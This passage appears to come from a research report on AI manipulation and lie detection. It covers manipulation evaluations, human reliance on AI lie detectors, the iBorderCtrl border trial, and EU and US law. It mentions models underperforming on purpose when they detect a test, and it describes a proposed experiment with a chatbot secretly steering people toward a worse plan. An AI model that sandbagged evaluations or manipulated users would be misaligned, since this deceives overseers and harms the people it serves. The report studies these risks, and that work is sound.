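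If a model reached that level, Google would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). Google could release the model only after an internal review accepted that argument. The review can consider whether other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. Google recommends moderately strong protection against theft of the model, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

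Google calls the level "exploratory", and the published definition gives no threshold for a substantial change in beliefs. Reversing 65% of people's views about imaginary funds, compared with 35% for flip cards, sounds substantial but is far from severe harm, and the framework gives no method for estimating severe harm from changes in beliefs.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. Akbulut and colleagues' study expands on the report's manipulation tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

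The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats harmful manipulation as one of four main systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the code and the AI Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, which developers can only estimate before release.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks, under the heading "deliberate underperformance". The concern also applies to manipulation tests, particularly those with obviously artificial instructions. In one of Jiang and colleagues' conditions, for example, the model earned 100 points if the customer chose the company's option.

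### Testing inference and influence together

No evaluation yet seems to measure both how accurately a model reads a real person and how much that knowledge changes the person's choices. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but their customers state their vulnerability outright, so the model doesn't have to infer it, and no real person makes a choice. Sabour and colleagues did measure people's choices, but all three of their agents had the same kind of personality data, so comparing the agents doesn't show what effect the data had. Theory-of-mind benchmarks test inference but not influence. Most personalisation experiments gave the model facts about people and didn't check what it would have inferred by itself.

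A joint test would vary how accurately the model knows the person and keep its goal the same. Suppose the vulnerability is anxiety about making decisions. Participants first complete an established questionnaire about it, and a week later they chat with an AI about an unrelated subject, such as planning a trip. They then choose between two phone plans with the help of a second chatbot. One plan is worse for everyone and would cost them $2 of their bonus. The chatbot always has the hidden goal of selling that plan, but the researchers randomly vary what it knows:

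1. It has no information about the participant.
2. It has the participant's earlier chat and has to draw its own conclusions.
3. It has the participant's real questionnaire score.
4. It has a false score, taken from someone with a very different result.

Before the conversation, the chatbot in the second group would also record its estimate of the participant's anxiety, which the researchers could compare with the questionnaire. Another group could talk to a chatbot with no hidden goal, to show how many people would choose the worse plan anyway.

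Suppose 40% of people choose the worse plan when the chatbot knows nothing about them, 48% when it has their real anxiety score, and 43% when it has only their earlier chat. Knowing the real score would then add eight percentage points, while inferring anxiety from the chat would add only three, so a model that was better at reading people could do more harm. If the real score added nothing, better inference about anxiety wouldn't make this chatbot more effective, and the researchers could look for a vulnerability that would. The false scores would show whether a wrong guess makes the chatbot less effective.

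Randomly assigning which chatbots receive the earlier chats matters because people who are easy to read may also be easier to sway. If every chatbot received the chats and researchers compared the people it read correctly with those it read wrongly, accuracy could seem to make the chatbot more persuasive even if it never used what it had inferred.

A large effect would not by itself be evidence of manipulation, because a chatbot might use the score to give an anxious person a clearer explanation. The researchers would therefore also need to count the manipulative tactics the chatbot used in each group. Afterwards, they could reveal the chatbot's goal, let participants choose again, and refund the $2 to anyone who lost it.

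The main practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, and for a rise from 40% to 42%, about 9,500. Most people are not especially anxious about choosing a phone plan, so the researchers would do better to use the questionnaire to recruit plenty of people who are.

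## Lie and emotion detectors in use, and the law

Google DeepMind used more than 10,000 participants to test how well Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people. The EU funded a lie detector for its borders, iBorderCtrl, which researchers tested on 32 people before trying it on travellers. The harm a weak detector does depends partly on how people respond to its verdicts, and two recent experiments measured those responses.

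### Who asks for a verdict

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, had 986 people each write a true statement and then a false one about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. The researchers used 1,536 of these statements to train and test a classifier built on BERT, an open language model from Google. It was right 67% of the time, correctly identifying 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths.

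Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and they knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 510.

| Group | Accused the writer of lying | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| Could ask for a verdict but never received one | 23.1% | 48.4% |
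| Could buy a verdict for £0.05 | 31.8% | 50.8% |
| Always saw the verdict | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Only 31% of the people who could buy the algorithm's verdict on a statement did so. These buyers accused 85% of the writers whose statements the algorithm labelled as lies, and 6% of the other writers. People who were shown the verdict without asking for it accused 40% of the writers labelled as lying and 13% of the others.

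People who pay for a verdict may follow it because they already trust algorithms, not because paying increases their trust. If 31% of people followed the algorithm as closely as the buyers did, and everyone else ignored it and accused a fifth of writers, a group that always saw the verdict would accuse about 40% of writers after a "lie" and 16% after a "truth", close to the observed rates. The buyers don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. Among people who asked for a verdict but never received one, 28% made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who didn't ask, and the difference was not statistically significant.

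People who thought the algorithm was better at detecting lies than the average person, or than they were themselves, were more likely to consult it. How guilty they expected to feel about a false accusation made no measurable difference.

Half the statements in this experiment were lies, so accusations were correct more often than they usually would be. If one statement in ten were a lie, a detector that correctly classified 67% of truths and 67% of lies would be right in only about 18% of its accusations. The classifier that von Schenk and colleagues built would do slightly worse, at 16%, because it flags nearly half of all true statements. If everyone used it as the buyers did, they would accuse about 456 of every 1,000 writers, 386 of them honest. Unaided people with the first group's error rates would accuse about 220.

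### When the detector is very sure

A second experiment seems to point the other way. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people ten short accounts each, on subjects such as surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. Each account came with a rating that the researchers had made up and attributed to an AI lie detector. They told some participants that the detector was right 54% of the time and others that it was right 89% of the time, and arranged its ratings to match.

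The AI and the participants used the same 100-point scale, from "certainly a lie" to "certainly true". When the AI rated an account as a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than its rating, and when it rated an account as true, their answers were on average 5 points closer to "lie". The more strongly the AI rated an account as a lie, the further participants' answers were from its rating.

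Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations, but some of this pattern could come from the rating scale. For example, a participant might rate two accounts at 60 on their own, and always answer halfway between that opinion and the AI's rating. If the AI rates one account at 45, the participant answers 52.5, which is 7.5 points above the AI's rating. If it rates the other at 5, the participant answers 32.5, which is 27.5 points above. The gap is larger for the confident accusation, even though the participant gave the AI the same weight both times. A better test of trust would be how often people reverse a verdict at each level of certainty.

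The participants made the good detector less useful. Its ratings alone had an AUC of 0.90, while the answers of people who saw them had an AUC of 0.76. People who saw the poor detector's ratings had an AUC of 0.57, not significantly better than the detector's own 0.54. (*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) mistakenly reports the AUCs of 0.90 and 0.76 as detection rates of 90% and 76%.) An earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, cited by Loconte and colleagues, had a similar result: a classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it.

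The two experiments are easier to reconcile if we compare only people who saw the verdict in the same way. Everyone in the second experiment saw the AI's rating whether they wanted it or not, as did the last group in the table, and both groups were readier to accept that someone was honest than that someone was lying. The heavy reliance on accusations came from the minority who had paid for a verdict. The way people saw a prediction also mattered in the *Golden Balls* study, where flags had more influence when shown before a clip than after it.

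Police forces and companies that buy a detector may behave more like the minority who paid, since they presumably expect it to work. But no experiment has tested this with officials, and the staff who use the detector may not share the buyer's confidence.

Reluctance to accuse is also less of a fault when lies are rare. If a reviewer ignores, at random, half of the statements a detector flags as lies, the remaining flags are no more accurate, but half as many honest people are accused.

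### From the polygraph to the border

A polygraph records heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity while someone answers questions. The National Research Council concluded in 2003 that polygraph tests about a specific incident distinguished lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfect, and that the polygraph was a poor way to screen employees. It also warned that people can learn to beat the test, as *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) points out.

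Later devices replaced the sensors with microphones and cameras. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested voice-analysis software for three years, spent £2.4 million, and decided it wasn't useful. In 2011 the UK Border Agency tried software that analysed travellers' faces and body heat at an immigration desk. American researchers tested an eye-tracking system called AVATAR on the southern US border. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik found that little was known about the results of these border trials.

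iBorderCtrl, which received €4.5 million from the EU's research programme, is better documented. Its lie detector came from researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University who had earlier built a system named Silent Talker. Before travelling, a person sat in front of a webcam and answered questions from an animated border guard. For each second of video, the software produced 38 numbers describing features such as blinks, head movements and redness of the face. A neural network used these to score each answer, and a real guard later saw the result on a tablet.

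To train and test the network, the researchers asked 32 volunteers to play honest or deceptive travellers. The deceptive ones received false identities and packed a bag of soap powder that stood in for drugs. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was about 74% for liars and 76% for honest people, but ranged from 10% to 100% for individual liars. When the same people appeared in both training and testing, accuracy rose to about 95%. That gap suggests the network had learned a lot about particular people that did not apply to others.

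Even if the average figures held at a real border, most of the people the system flagged would be telling the truth unless at least a quarter of all travellers were lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that if 5% of travellers lied, fewer than 14% of those flagged would be liars.

A reporter tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019. According to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), she answered all 16 questions honestly, and the software judged four of her answers false. This is consistent with the published error rate. If the software has a 24% chance of judging each honest answer false, an honest traveller can expect about four such errors in 16 questions and has about a 1% chance of getting none.

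The Hungarian officer told her that she needed further checks because of her result, but nobody carried them out. She learned her score only by formally requesting it under European privacy law. The test was voluntary. The Intercept noted that someone refused entry would usually not find out whether the test had contributed to the decision.

The iBorderCtrl pilot in Hungary, Greece and Latvia was due to end in August 2019, but much of its documentation is still secret. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued the EU research agency for access. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had to publish general ethical and legal evaluations of lie-detection technology. Biometric Update's *Partial success in transparency lawsuit into EU’s AI lie detector research* reports that the agency could keep evaluations specific to iBorderCtrl secret.

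Breyer appealed, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in checking the science behind a publicly funded project. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023, but DeBandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, notes that the judges rejected part of the lower court's reasoning. They said the project's duty to respect fundamental rights was no reason to presume that it had respected them.

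Private use is harder to trace. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe lie detectors as relatively widespread in some American industries, including insurance. HireVue, an American company whose software scores recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025, and three of its provisions matter most here. The first concerns manipulation. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

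- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- They materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act applies whether or not the company intended the distortion. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. But it must be significant, which excludes a good deal of deception. If the buyer's agent invents a rival car and the seller drops her price by $400, a regulator might not consider her loss significant. A chatbot that tricks thousands of people into buying a slightly worse book is harder to judge, because the Act also counts harm to groups. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the rules, state that common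 and legitimate advertising practices aren't in themselves harmful manipulation.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities, with the same threshold of significant harm. It doesn't require deception, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The recitals give extreme poverty as an example. A seller's need to pay rent by Friday may not qualify, and a fear of conflict almost certainly doesn't.

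The third ban stops employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It applies whether or not the system causes harm. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The ban, however, mentions only emotions. Software that spots a drowsy driver is outside the definition, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

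The ban also depends on whose emotions the software infers. A call centre can use the software to monitor anger in its customers but not in its employees. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives customer monitoring as an example of a high-risk use, which the Act allows subject to conditions.

### Lie detectors are high-risk, not banned

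The Act also classifies AI lie detectors for police and border authorities as high-risk. The European Commission interprets this broadly for police, to include software that analyses facial expressions, eye movements, body language or the voice for signs of deception. Software that transcribes an interview and marks changes of tone is not included if it does not assess honesty. A system like iBorderCtrl would therefore be lawful under the Act if it met the requirements for high-risk systems, though other EU or national laws could still forbid it.

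Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the category that includes lie detectors and emotion recognition. The three bans remain in force. Since August 2026, a separate rule has also required that people be told when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, with an exception for some criminal investigations.

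Once the requirements apply, developers will have to assess risks, report accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum percentage, so it doesn't clearly rule out a detector that is right 67% of the time. Human oversight alone is a doubtful remedy, because reviewers in the experiments either made a good detector's results less accurate or failed to improve a poor one's.

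The European Commission expresses serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability and how expressions vary between cultures and situations. But the draft guidelines only interpret the law, so they can't turn a high-risk use into a banned one.

### Inference from text alone

The EU's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, but much of the best evidence about what AI can infer comes from text. An employer that used software to detect sadness in a worker's voice would break the law. The emotion ban would not apply if the software detected sadness from what the worker wrote in emails, because the meaning of text is not biometric data. The way a person types may count as biometric data.

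Other parts of the Act depend on what a system is for, not what data it uses, so they cover text in some settings. The table shows how the Act applies to several cases.

| Use of AI | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police check a witness's written statement for contradictions | High-risk, as a tool for evaluating evidence |
| An employer screens written job applications for lies | High-risk, as a recruitment tool |
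| A car insurer looks for lies in a written claim | Not on the high-risk list |
| A companion chatbot infers loneliness from messages | Not on the high-risk list, unless it also uses biometric data such as the voice |
| A buyer's agent judges whether a seller's "final offer" is a bluff | Not on the high-risk list |

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities still apply in the last three cases, but only if the system's influence causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Merely inferring that someone is lonely or bluffing doesn't meet that test. The EU's data protection law restricts some of these inferences. It treats health information as sensitive, so a company that infers depression from messages generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

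### American law

American rules depend more on who is using a detector. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or asking workers or job applicants to take a lie detector test. It covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and similar devices when someone uses the results to judge a person's honesty. Government employers are exempt. The Act also allows restricted use of polygraphs by some security and pharmaceutical companies, and by employers investigating a theft or similar loss.

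The law protects people only as workers, so it does not cover a traveller, an insurance claimant or someone selling a car. It also describes a lie detector as a mechanical or electrical device, so it is unclear whether it applies to software that reads an email. Massachusetts has its own ban on lie detectors in employment. In 2023 a job applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that software used to analyse his recorded video interview was a lie detector. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024 without deciding whether the allegation was correct.

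Biometric privacy is mostly a matter of state law. The best-known statute, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires private companies to give written notice and obtain written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The statute regulates how companies collect and handle the data, not how accurately they interpret it, so an applicant who consented can't sue under the statute merely because the software wrongly labels them dishonest.

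Neither statute is aimed at manipulation. Federal consumer law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and this prohibition could cover a sales chatbot that invents a deadline or a company that exaggerates its lie detector's accuracy. It is much less clear whether the prohibition would cover a chatbot that infers from a customer's messages that they are short of money and then makes a truthful, well-timed offer.
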